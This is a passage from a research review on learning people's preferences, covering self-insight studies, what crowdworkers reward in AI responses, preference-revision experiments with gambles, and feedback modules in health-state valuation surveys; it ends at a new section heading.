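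A second study suggests a reason. Thirty GPs judged patients on a computer that hid every cue until they chose to reveal it. The typical doctor looked at more than six cues per patient, although only about four had a measurable effect on the average doctor's judgments. For the 19 doctors whose policies had stayed much the same since the first task, stated importance correlated at 0.65 with how often they looked at a cue, but only 0.46 with how much it affected their judgments. They may have been reporting what they had paid attention to, or an idea of what ought to matter may have shaped both where they looked and what they said. Harries found support for both explanations.

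Keswani and colleagues found something similar in their kidney-allocation study. At the end of the last session, participants rated how much each feature of a patient had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the fitted weights among people who gave the most consistent answers, who relied on few features but still reported others as relevant. The difference between groups was borderline statistically significant, and it did not appear when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in writing.

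These results are a problem for an analyst who shows people a description of the model. A doctor who checks every patient's weight may object to a model in which weight has no influence, even if the model is right about her prescriptions. In that case, her objection would be poor evidence that the model is wrong.

### What people say they want from AI

Chen and colleagues looked for a similar gap in people's ratings of AI responses. They analysed data from 1,396 crowdworkers living in 35 countries, taken from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important it was that an AI system's responses have certain attributes, such as being factual, safe, creative or helpful. The analysis used seven of these attributes. Participants then held a median of six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four language models answered the same message, and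 the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covered 29,347 rated responses from 21 models.

To find out what these ratings rewarded, Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each response's text. They designed seven to approximate the surveyed attributes. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalised words, and for "safe" they counted phrases expressing caution. The other five, including length and refusals, were not in the survey.

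Among answers to the same message, length had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with a rating 1.93 points higher, and the same increase in refusals and disclaimers with a rating 2.14 points lower. Cautious phrases had almost no association with ratings.

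The main test asked whether people who rated an attribute as more important also rewarded it more:

weight on the attribute = β + γ × stated importance

β is the weight for a person of average stated importance, and γ is how much the weight rises with stated importance. If people's stated priorities match their ratings, γ should be positive. With the text measures, the average γ across the seven attributes was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25.

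This could mean that people have little self-insight, or that the text measures are poor. The count of numbers and capitalised words, for instance, was almost unrelated to how factual people found a response. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how factual, safe or creative other participants had found each language model. When they analysed both measures together, along with a third that combined all 12 text features, the average γ was 0.85 for other people's perceptions and zero for the original text measures. The match was also specific to each attribute, because the relationship disappeared when they paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute.

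People therefore seem to know something about their priorities, but in terms of the impressions that models give. Someone who says she values factual answers tends to favour models that others perceive as factual, though her statement is a poor guide to which features of the text she rewards. Some of the difference between these two measures may be statistical, since an average of many people's perceptions is less noisy than a crude word count.

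Comments about particular conversations were more informative about length. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The pattern held when the analysis used only requests from earlier conversations. The estimated effect was large enough to roughly cancel the average reward for length if someone asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations. Relative priorities from the survey added no detectable information about this weight. The rules used to find requests about length caught only about a fifth of them, so the true relationship could be stronger or weaker.

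The reasons people gave for their choices mostly reflected their impressions of the responses. If a participant said she had chosen a response because it was helpful, she usually also rated it as helpful, but her reason was only weakly related to the measured properties of the text. Such reasons are less useful than "it's bedtime", because the analyst can't tell from them which feature to add.

### How much personal information helps prediction

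Predicting held-out choices is a better test of a preference model. Chen and colleagues built a pooled model, which uses everyone's ratings to make the same kind of prediction for each person. It correctly ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs of responses. They then added different kinds of personal information, and separately tried a more flexible pooled model with no personal information.

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
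|---|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to other people's perceptions | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Add comments from the person's other conversations | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add the person's taste for particular language models | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
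| Use a more flexible pooled model | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 points means about one more correct pair in 770. The more flexible pooled model gained about one in 90.

The analysis found lasting differences between people, especially in how much they rewarded length, so these small gains don't mean that everyone wants the same thing. But six conversations are too few to measure those differences. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated feature weights from each, the average correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.02. Simulations showed that correlations this low are expected with so little data, even if people do differ.

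PRISM-X, a follow-up by Kirk and colleagues (2026), supports the same conclusion. According to Chen and colleagues, it re-recruited 530 of the original participants two years later and found that training a language model further on one person's preferences brought only marginal gains over using pooled preferences.

Neither study showed people a fitted model and asked them to correct it, so neither tests the loop directly. But they suggest that if an analyst fits a personal model to six conversations, most of what is specific to the user in that model will be noise. If the analyst shows it to her, she might rightly fail to recognise herself in it. For this kind of data, the analyst would do better to start with a good pooled model and ask her about concrete features such as length.

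### Picking one's own policy out of a line-up

Recognition may still be easier than recall. Many people can't describe a face well enough for someone else to draw it, but can pick it out of a row of photographs. Preferences might work the same way. The flat-hunter may be unable to say that ten minutes less travel is worth £60 to her, but still be able to recognise an accurate model of her preferences.

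In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) asked people to pick their own fitted policy, a model of how they make judgments, out of a set. Chen and colleagues cite the study to support the view that self-insight is real but partial, and depends on how researchers measure it.

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) reports a test in which 32 British GPs tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that also included other doctors' policies. Some policies were statistical models fitted to the doctors' decisions, and others were the doctors' own descriptions of how they prescribed. The GPs were no better at identifying their own stated policies than their fitted ones.

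It is encouraging that doctors were no worse at recognising their fitted models than their own descriptions, but equal scores don't show that they were good at either task. The comparison may also have been uneven, because stated policies are harder to tell apart in a line-up if they resemble one another more than fitted policies do, as they did in the thesis. In that case, doctors could have known their own statements better than their fitted models and still scored no higher on them.

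The results give little support to the idea that recognition reveals knowledge people can't put into words. Harries considered and rejected the explanation that doctors had self-insight they couldn't state.

In a line-up of five policies, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, so if five of ten participants choose correctly, the result is unlikely to be luck (the probability of five or more correct guesses is about 3%). But the difficulty of the task depends on the other policies in the set. People can easily reject a model that puts nearly all its weight on the patient's occupation. A model from a colleague with similar habits is much harder to reject, and a fitted model with one moderate error will usually look more like the colleague's. To find out whether people can catch such errors, an analyst needs to alter each participant's model by known amounts and see how large an error the participant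 notices.

### Choosing between a learned model and a written rule

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had people compare two models of their own preferences in much more detail. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit that passes on surplus food from shops and other donors. Someone has to decide which organisation receives each donation. Choosing the nearest one may save volunteers a long drive, but one further away may serve poorer people. The researchers wanted to build an algorithm that reflected the views of staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations.

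Each participant helped create two preference models. For the learned model, they chose between two possible recipients at a time, who differed in features such as travel time, poverty rate and the date of the last donation. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to these choices. For the rule model, participants wrote a scoring system that gave points to each feature, tried it on three to five pairs, and then adjusted it. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned models. Lee and colleagues used both methods because they wanted people to develop their views by moving between cases and principles.

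Fifteen participants then chose which model represented them better, in a session that lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Before the session, the researchers asked them to judge 50 new pairs and used these pairs to test both models. The researchers labelled the models "X" and "Y", put their scores on the same scale, and drew graphs showing how each feature affected the score. They also told participants how well each model's predictions matched their answers, and went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant.

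Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. All but one decided mainly by how closely the model matched their beliefs. Many who preferred the learned model had built it last, so it reflected their current thinking. Others liked its more nuanced weights, or the way scores changed smoothly instead of in steps. Four of the five who chose their own rules thought those rules were better at weighing what mattered and ignoring what didn't. A learned model might, for example, keep giving larger organisations more points even though the participant disagreed with that.

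The learned models predicted an average of 83% of the new choices, compared with 78% for the rules, among the 14 people with scores for both. They did better for ten people and worse for three. For one of those three, the learned model predicted only 56% of the choices, barely better than tossing a coin, while the rules predicted 80%.

This is some evidence that people can examine a fitted model and object to particular parts of it, but only weak evidence that they can recognise an accurate one. If everyone had chosen at random, the learned model would still have won by ten to five or better 15% of the time. Participants had also seen how well each model predicted their answers, so they didn't have to rely on self-insight alone. And both models came from the participants themselves. A stricter test would have hidden the scores and included a model built from someone else's choices.

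Some participants also wanted different things from a model of themselves. One man who worked for a recipient organisation chose his rules over the learned model, although the rules predicted 76% of his choices and the learned model predicted 90%. He didn't trust his answers to individual pairs, and believed that policy should rest on principles. A staff member chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice, although she liked how her rules, which favoured poorer neighbourhoods, pushed her beyond day-to-day concerns.

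Her two models differed partly because the pairs reminded her of real deliveries, while writing rules encouraged her to think about ideals. Another participant, a volunteer, had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones, then decided while writing the rules that size shouldn't matter. When answering new pairs, the volunteer checked whether that principle held up. This looks more like constructing a preference than finding one, and an analyst who had fitted a model to the first set of answers could not have known what the volunteer would decide.

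Staff also learned from other people's models. They found that some colleagues favoured medium-sized organisations while others favoured large ones. One employee had thought volunteers cared a great deal about travel time, but began to question this when she saw that their models gave it less weight than she expected. Seeing that a colleague's model differs from one's own can be useful even if neither model is exactly right.

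### Preferences that drift

Any test of recognition also has to allow for change between the day people make their choices and the day they see the model. In the kidney study, participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each session. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five took a little over eight days. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled. The 6% to 20% rate of changed answers mentioned earlier comes from these repeated pairs.

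Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs. Agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Some disagreement is inevitable with only 60 answers per model, but that alone would not make disagreement grow with time. The change was much greater for some people than for others. One type of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both relatively unstable than for people who were stable on both measures.

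When the way a person makes choices changes, it isn't obvious which version the model should match. People who come to rely on fewer features may have worked out what matters to them, or they may be tired. Someone who keeps changing how much weight they give each feature may still be forming a view, or may think each case deserves fresh consideration. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

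GPs' weights also changed in Harries's research. For ten of the 30 GPs, the weights fitted to the second task did not correlate significantly with those fitted to the first. The second task presented information differently, so the change wasn't purely due to the passage of time. But if those GPs had looked at a model from the first task after finishing the second, they could reasonably have said it was wrong.

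Suppose a model predicts a person's usual answer perfectly, and she departs from that answer 15% of the time. If the analyst shows her 20 predictions, she will reject three on average. She has about a 35% chance of rejecting at least four, the number that suggested a missing feature when the model was 95% confident in each prediction. To avoid wrongly concluding that a feature is missing, the analyst can ask her some of the earlier questions again in the same session. If she contradicts her own past answers as often as she contradicts the model, the rejections are no reason to change the model.

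The analyst can also avoid asking her to recognise a model. Suppose two models predict different choices in a case, one of them matches her usual preferences, and she again follows those preferences 85% of the time. Her choice in that case will identify the right model 85% of the time. If she judges five such cases and her departures from her usual preferences are independent, the majority of her choices will identify it about 97% of the time. She doesn't have to know her own weights or see the models, but the method only works if one of the two models is good.

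## Do people revise choices that conflict with their principles?

Decision analysts have long shown clients where their answers conflict and asked what they would like to change. Economists have since tested how people respond. Most of their experiments use gambles, because the theory of choice under risk specifies precisely which choices conflict. People change many of their choices, but how many depends on the principle and on how the researcher presents it.

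### Measuring one preference by two routes

In their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa advise analysts to look for conflicts. The analyst is trying to build a client's utility function, which gives each outcome a number. A gamble's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, and the client should prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility.

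Suppose a client faces gambles with prizes between nothing and £1,000. The analyst gives nothing a utility of 0 and £1,000 a utility of 1, then asks which sure amounts are as good as particular gambles. The client says £400 for certain is as good as a coin toss between nothing and £1,000, so £400 has a utility of 0.5. She also says £650 for certain is as good as a coin toss between £400 and £1,000, so £650 has a utility of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

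The analyst then tries a different method, asking her what chance of winning £1,000, with nothing otherwise, would be as good as £650 for certain. She says 85%, which makes the utility of £650 equal to 0.85.

To show her why the difference matters, the analyst works out what each figure implies for a choice she hasn't made: £650 for certain, or an 80% chance of £1,000. The gamble has a utility of 0.8, so she should take it if the utility of £650 is 0.75 and refuse it if the utility is 0.85. Suppose she says she would take the £650. At least one of her answers about coin tosses must then change, but it isn't clear which. If £400 has a utility of 0.5, she overstated what the second coin toss is worth. If she keeps her answers of £650 for that toss and 85%, the utility of £400 must be 0.7, and she overstated what the first toss is worth. The analyst asks about both tosses again and repeats the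 process until her answers agree.

She might also stand by everything she said. The two routes have to agree only if she accepts expected utility as the way to combine probabilities and prizes. If she doesn't, the rule has to change to fit her answers.

### Allais and Savage

The best-known dispute over that rule began in Paris in 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais put some hypothetical gambles to the American statistician Leonard Savage. The table shows the gambles as Savage later published them, in dollars and as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

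| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage preferred A to B, and D to C. Many people do, since A guarantees a fortune, while C and D both probably pay nothing and D has the much larger prize. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Savage's own theory included the sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore tickets that pay the same whichever option they choose. The principle is closely related to the independence axiom of expected utility, and no utility function can produce both of his preferences.

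After laying the gambles out by ticket, Savage switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought there was no error, because it can be reasonable to value certainty for its own sake. The sure-thing principle did not determine which choice Savage should change. He could have kept D and switched from A to B, which would have been just as consistent but meant taking the riskier gamble both times.

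### Early experiments

Researchers then tested whether other people would do as Savage did. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews this work. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon reported on business executives who made choices, read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory, and then discussed them with him for about half an hour. Most of their choices followed the principles either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that he had nudged the executives towards the principles during the discussions.

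In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky reported an experiment that used written arguments instead of conversation. Twenty-nine people made hypothetical choices like Allais's, read an argument for the position they had not taken, and chose again. Violating the sure-thing principle was still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They found the argument against the principle more convincing, but in the Allais problem most of them chose in line with expected utility.

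### Asking people for their principles first

In these experiments the researcher supplied the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead asked 110 people, mainly students at Ohio State University, which principles they wanted to follow. Participants saw each rule as a diagram, with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles, and decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. For example, if someone adopted transitivity and preferred A to B and B to C, the rule would choose A over C for her. The decision could affect their pay.

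The experiment covered six standard rules and the opposite of each, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A", to catch people who would agree to anything.

Participants then made 33 choices between gambles. The researchers had picked these gambles because earlier experiments suggested that people would break the rules on them. Whenever a participant broke a rule she had adopted, the computer showed her the rule beside her choices. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. The table shows the share of people who adopted each rule and how they responded to their violations. For the few remaining violations in each row, people either changed their choices and dropped the rule, or made a change that left a conflict.

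| Rule | Adopted the rule | Changed the gamble choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance: take the gamble with the better chance of reaching any given prize | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Consistency: make the same choice every time | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if A is best of three, it beats either of the others alone | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
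| Independence: mixing the same third gamble into both options changes nothing | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that both options share changes nothing | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All six rules | About 85% | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 11% | 20% | 35% | 33% |

People were no better at following rules they had adopted than other rules. They broke adopted rules 30% of the time and other rules 24% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when they cleanly resolved a conflict between their choices and an adopted rule, they changed their choices and kept the rule 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

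People changed their choices in 47% of cases overall, but the rate differed greatly between rules. Stochastic dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 violations because the experiment tested it often and people broke it often. If all six rules counted equally, the average rate would be about 57%.

People left the most conflicts unrevised for the three rules that involve mixtures of gambles. They may have rejected what those rules implied, or they may not have seen why their choices broke the rules. Fatigue may also have contributed. In a version where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unrevised at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

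A follow-up with 500 people online looked only at independence and found less support for it. People changed their gamble choices to fit the rule they had adopted in 31% of violations, whether that rule was independence or its opposite. Much of the revising may therefore have come from a willingness to follow whatever rule was on the screen.

The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices in 36% of conflicts over independence and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. This is some evidence against the view that people give up their violations once they have thought carefully. One participant offered another explanation, saying the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make. For someone who barely prefers one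 gamble to another, a rule may just be a convenient way to decide.

### Inconsistent choices about retirement

Benjamin and colleagues showed people the conflicts in their choices without stating a rule. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement, with each gamble paying a fixed amount to spend every year from age 65. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them repeated the exercise.

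The students saw the same investments described in several ways. In one version, a plan might have a 50% chance of success at age 35 and another 50% chance at age 50, while in another it had a single 25% chance of success. Among students who later returned, 26% of first choices between such plans changed with the description. These comparisons broke the independence axiom into steps that people could understand without training.

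When two choices conflicted, the computer displayed both and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. A student who said the choices should match then picked the one she preferred. She could also change her mind and keep both as they were, or reverse both. As a placebo, the computer asked the same questions about some pairs of choices that already agreed. When a student's choices formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, she could rank the options or decline to.

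Students who attended both sessions revised 46% of their conflicting choices towards consistency but changed only 1.9% of the placebo pairs, so the invitation to reconsider was not enough to make people change their answers. By the end of the second session, conflicts between descriptions had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and circles from 38.1% to 5.3%.

One kind of conflict did not become less common. Suppose an investor turns down a safe plan at 35 and has to choose between two investments at 50. According to expected utility theory, the plan she turned down should not affect the later choice. The rate of conflicts with this principle was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Some people may think that what they gave up is relevant, but it did not shift the students' choices in any one direction.

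After reconsidering, students chose the riskier investments slightly more often. In the fitted model, this increase comes from fewer errors rather than a change in risk aversion. The model describes each student with a single number for risk aversion, plus random error in each answer. Average risk aversion did not change systematically, while the variance of the errors fell by about 70%. The average student was tolerant enough of risk to prefer the riskier option in most of the gambles, so many of the initial safe choices were errors according to the model, and risky choices became more common as errors became rarer. This explanation depends on the model having the right form.

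The errors fell right after the computer pointed out the students' conflicts, so comparing the two sessions is a better test. The share of choices that matched across sessions rose from 68.1% for first choices to 72.2% for final choices. If students had resolved their conflicts arbitrarily, it would not have risen. The gain in stability was small, though, compared with the fall in conflicts.

When students revised a choice, they said in 46% of cases that they had made a mistake, and in another 38% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the principles, but the second suggests that students formed the preference during the experiment.

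### Did the experiments push people towards consistency?

Participants may do what they think the researcher wants, a problem known as experimenter demand. Telling people that their choices conflict invites them to resolve the conflict. Benjamin and colleagues admit that their wording did this slightly by telling participants that "in one question you chose" one option, "but in another question" the other. They recommend replacing "but" with "and". They also labelled matching options with the same letters, which may have hinted that the choices ought to match. However, few students said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, and those who kept a conflict gave this reason more often than those who resolved one.

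Nielsen and Rehbeck argue in their defence that participants had chosen the rules themselves and that few accepted the opposite rules. Benjamin and colleagues reply that a simple rule can be seductive when nobody mentions a reason to break it. The opposite rules don't supply such a reason, because they are absurd. Someone can reject "if you prefer A to B, take B" without being asked to consider reasons to break the original rule, such as regret or the value of certainty.

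However, people revise their choices in both directions when some read an argument for a principle and others read one against it. At the University of Osnabrück, 147 people made Allais-type choices for real money. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument for it, those who had followed it read Allais's argument against it, and everyone chose again. Of the 60 people who read Savage's argument, 32 switched to following the principle. But 33 of the 87 who read Allais's argument switched to breaking it, so the overall rate of violations stayed at about 41%. Before people read the arguments, violations were split about equally between the two possible patterns. Afterwards, 50 people chose the pattern Allais defended and only 11 chose the reverse, for which there is no well-known argument.

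This suggests that people correct a violation more readily when they see no good reason for it. It also means that an analyst who presents only one side's argument will partly determine the answer.

### The dispute in 2026

Two papers published in early 2026 revisited Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data, allowing for many answers coming from the same people. They tested whether people who broke a standard rule changed their choices to fit it more often than people who broke the opposite rule changed theirs to fit that one. This was true across all the rules together, but for individual rules the difference was clear only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

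Some of the other four results are more informative than others. The original data contain only seven violations of the opposite of consistency, because so few people adopted it, and only eight of the opposite of branch independence. Comparisons that small could easily miss a real difference, and people did revise their choices to satisfy consistency in 79% of the cases where they had violated it. The evidence against independence is stronger because the online experiment recorded hundreds of violations of both independence and its opposite and found no difference. Bayle and colleagues point out that this agrees with many earlier experiments in which people kept their Allais-type choices.

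They also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, testing only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. People who had adopted the rule and broken it changed, on average, 21% of the offending choices to fit it, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect held but was smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the same measure gave 71% and 17%. Inattention may explain part of the drop, since 78% of people in the new experiment adopted the rule and 51% adopted its opposite, which means at least 29% adopted both.

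Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to make it less biased against choices that violate the rules. They left out the absurd rules and called the remaining ones "choice assistants". They also displayed the gambles so that people could see when they would regret choosing one option over the other. At the end, participants reviewed all their choices related to a rule together, whether or not any of them conflicted. Fewer people adopted the rules under this design: 83% adopted stochastic dominance, 68% transitivity and 40% branch independence.

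The main analysis covered 237 people and four rules. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About a quarter of all cases fit one of these definitions, and about 70% of those were intentional. When another 112 people saw the gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, nobody violated stochastic dominance, but most of the clear violations of the other rules were still intentional.

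Much of the difference between Herweg and colleagues' results and Nielsen and Rehbeck's arises because the two studies counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied only people who had adopted a rule and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues also included people who had never adopted the rule, and when they left those people out, the share of intentional violations fell sharply.

| Rule | Intentional, everyone counted | Intentional, only people who first adopted the rule |
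|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Both ways of counting are reasonable, but for different questions. Economists who ask whether expected utility is a standard of rationality have reason to count people who never accepted a rule and keep breaking it, because such people show that the rule isn't binding on everyone. But people who never accepted the rule have nothing to revise, since their choices don't conflict with their own principles. The right-hand column is the relevant one for people whose choices did conflict with a rule they had adopted. In that column, mistakes clearly outnumber intentional violations only for stochastic dominance.

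"Intentional" may also be too strong for some of these cases. A person who hadn't adopted a rule, broke it, and then made no changes at the end counts as having broken it on purpose, though she may only have been tired or uninterested. Herweg and colleagues considered this possibility and noted that 29% of the intentional cases involved a change of mind about the rule, which rules out inertia in those cases. It remains possible in many of the others.

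### What a value-learning system should do with a conflict

Most preference models treat contradictory answers as noise around a single consistent set of preferences. That is reasonable if a person who is shown the contradiction says she made a mistake. But if she has heard Savage's argument and still prefers A and D, the model is misspecified. It needs another feature, perhaps one that marks an outcome as certain, just as the assistant's model needed a feature for bedtime.

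The system therefore has to find out which kind of person it is dealing with. It can ask whether the person accepts the principle before showing them the conflict, and then give the best reason for each way of resolving it. It should also let them leave the conflict unresolved, because forcing a choice may lead it to record a preference they don't have. Suppose the assistant's user says that messages from all her colleagues should be treated alike, but she always lets her manager's through. She might drop the rule, start holding back her manager's messages, or say that she wants to keep the rule and can't explain the exception. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people kept both the principle and the choice that conflicted with it more than a third of the time.

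Even when a person willingly revises a choice, the revision needs testing, because she could have made her choices consistent in more than one way. None of these experiments tested whether people's revised choices predicted their real decisions, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the assumption that reconsidered choices are closer to what people really want. A system can begin to test this by checking whether her original or revised answers better predict held-out choices she makes on another day.

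## Does feedback improve health surveys and patient decision aids?

Health researchers have tried this kind of feedback on a larger scale than economists have, and outside the laboratory. In surveys that put values on states of health, respondents review a ranking derived from their own answers, which mainly helps them notice conflicts among those answers. Some decision aids for patients calculate which treatment best fits what the patient says matters to her, which is closer to a prediction.

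### Putting a value on a state of health

Health economists often need a common scale to compare treatments that do different things, such as relieving pain and restoring movement. The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire that describes health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each dimension has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. Researchers ask members of the public to value some of these states.

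The main method is the time trade-off. Suppose an interviewer asks a woman whether she would rather live ten years with moderate pain and slight difficulty walking, or fewer years in full health. She would choose eight healthy years, but not six. At seven she can't decide, so the state has a value of 7/10, or 0.7, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

The respondent may consider some states worse than being dead. If she would rather die now than spend ten years in the worst state, the interviewer adds ten years of full health before it. She then compares those twenty years with a shorter life in full health. If six healthy years seem equally good to her, she is giving up four healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, and the worst state has a value of (6 − 10)/10 = −0.4. The lowest possible value is −1, when she would give up all ten healthy years.

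Each respondent values only ten health states. The researchers then fit a model to everyone's answers and use it to predict the average value of each of the 3,125 states.

### Reviewing one's own ranking

Early EQ-5D-5L surveys produced many contradictory answers. *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off* (Ludwig, Graf von der Schulenburg and Greiner, 2017) reports that at least 20% of respondents in the first studies did not give the worst health state the lowest value. The EuroQol Group, which develops the questionnaire, responded by testing several changes to the interview, including a feedback module.

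After the ten valuations, the module shows the respondent all ten states in the order that her values imply. If she gave 0.7 to moderate pain with slight difficulty walking, and later gave 0.75 to the same state with severe anxiety added, the second state will appear above the first. She can flag any state that looks misplaced but can't value it again, and the researchers leave the flagged state's value out of the analysis.

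The ranking comes from her ten answers, without a fitted model, so it contains no predictions about health states she has not judged. The researchers later fit a model that predicts values for thousands of such states, but respondents never see its predictions. Her flag shows the researchers that 0.75 is wrong, but not whether she would now say 0.6 or 0.2.

Respondents generally liked the module. In the German study, 86% of those who returned a questionnaire afterwards said they liked being able to review and correct their answers. One said it had been impossible to remember all the earlier answers during the interview. However, the interviewers reported that some people needed strong encouragement to look at the ten health states again.

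### Effects on consistency

In these studies, a respondent counts as inconsistent if she values one health state above another that is better on at least one dimension and worse on none. In *Evaluation of Split Version and Feedback Module*, Wong, Shah and colleagues counted such respondents in the Netherlands and Hong Kong. In their crossover study, interviewers switched between two versions of the interview after every 25 or 30 respondents. But the versions differed in whether people valued states worse than death separately, not in whether they received feedback. The results for the feedback module seem to compare the same people's answers before and after they removed some.

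In the German pilot, Ludwig and colleagues randomly assigned 100 people to the existing interview and 100 to a new one that included the module. The new interview differed in two other ways, so the clearest evidence about the module again comes from comparing answers before and after it. Forty people removed at least one answer, most often their value for the worst state.

In *Assessing the Use of a Feedback Module*, Wong, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2017) describe the largest of the studies, a survey of 1,014 people used to produce official values for Hong Kong. About a third of respondents removed at least one answer, and together they removed 5% of all answers.

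| Study | People who saw the module | Inconsistent before | Inconsistent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, crossover | 404 | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| Hong Kong, crossover | 403 | 31.8% | 22.3% |
| Germany, pilot | 100 | 13% | 6% |
| Hong Kong, main survey | 1,014 | 28.3% | 19.2% |

The figures all fall, but they could hardly have risen, because deleting an answer can remove a conflict but never create one. Whether people deleted the right answers is more informative, and the main Hong Kong survey gives some evidence that they did. Of the 58 respondents who had one inconsistent state and removed exactly one answer, 38 (66%) eliminated the inconsistency. Deleting one of the ten answers at random would do so at most 20% of the time.

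In the study by Wong and colleagues, 147 people who had been inconsistent removed answers, and 92 of them (63%) eliminated all their inconsistencies. Wong and colleagues report a higher rate, 84%, but their results table shows that this figure covers everyone who removed answers. Of those 340 people, 285 ended with no inconsistencies, including 193 who had none to begin with. Another 140 respondents had inconsistencies and removed nothing.

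The 193 people who were already consistent may be the more interesting group. Only some pairs of states have a logically required order. A respondent might see that she has ranked severe pain above severe depression and realise that she would put them the other way round, while an automatic check for contradictions would accept either order. If these people were noticing errors like this, the module was helping them find errors about what they value as well as slips. But they couldn't give new answers, so there is no way to tell.

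### Effects on the estimated values

The German pilot found no significant change in average values after people removed answers. In Hong Kong, Wong and colleagues fitted their model with and without the removed answers. Excluding these answers lowered the predicted value of the worst health state from −0.80 to −0.86 and changed the values of the mildest states by less than 0.01. They concluded that the removals had no major effect on the model's predictions.

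The model did fit slightly better without the removed answers. Its Akaike information criterion (lower is better) fell from 1.543 to 1.504 per observation. This is weak evidence of improvement because the two scores come from different sets of answers. If people remove the answers that fit least well with the rest, the model's fit will improve whether or not it more accurately describes what they want.

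Wong and colleagues didn't test either model on held-out choices. After the module, every respondent also chose one health state from each of seven pairs, but the researchers used these choices to help fit both models. They could instead have fitted the model to the time trade-off answers alone, once with the removed answers and once without, and checked which version better predicted the choices.

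Corrections may still be useful even though they have little effect on average values. Random slips largely cancel out across a thousand people, so removing them should not change an average much. But ten answers from one person are too few for slips to cancel out reliably, so a single bad answer can seriously distort a model of that person. The health surveys weren't designed to model individuals, so we can't tell from them how much feedback would improve such a model.

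The module can also change how much each group's answers count. The Hong Kong respondents who removed answers were younger and more educated than the others, and fewer of them had experienced serious illness. This probably mattered little, since only 5% of answers were removed. It could matter more in a system that relies on users to correct it, since some users will make many more corrections than others.

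### How decision aids show people a choice

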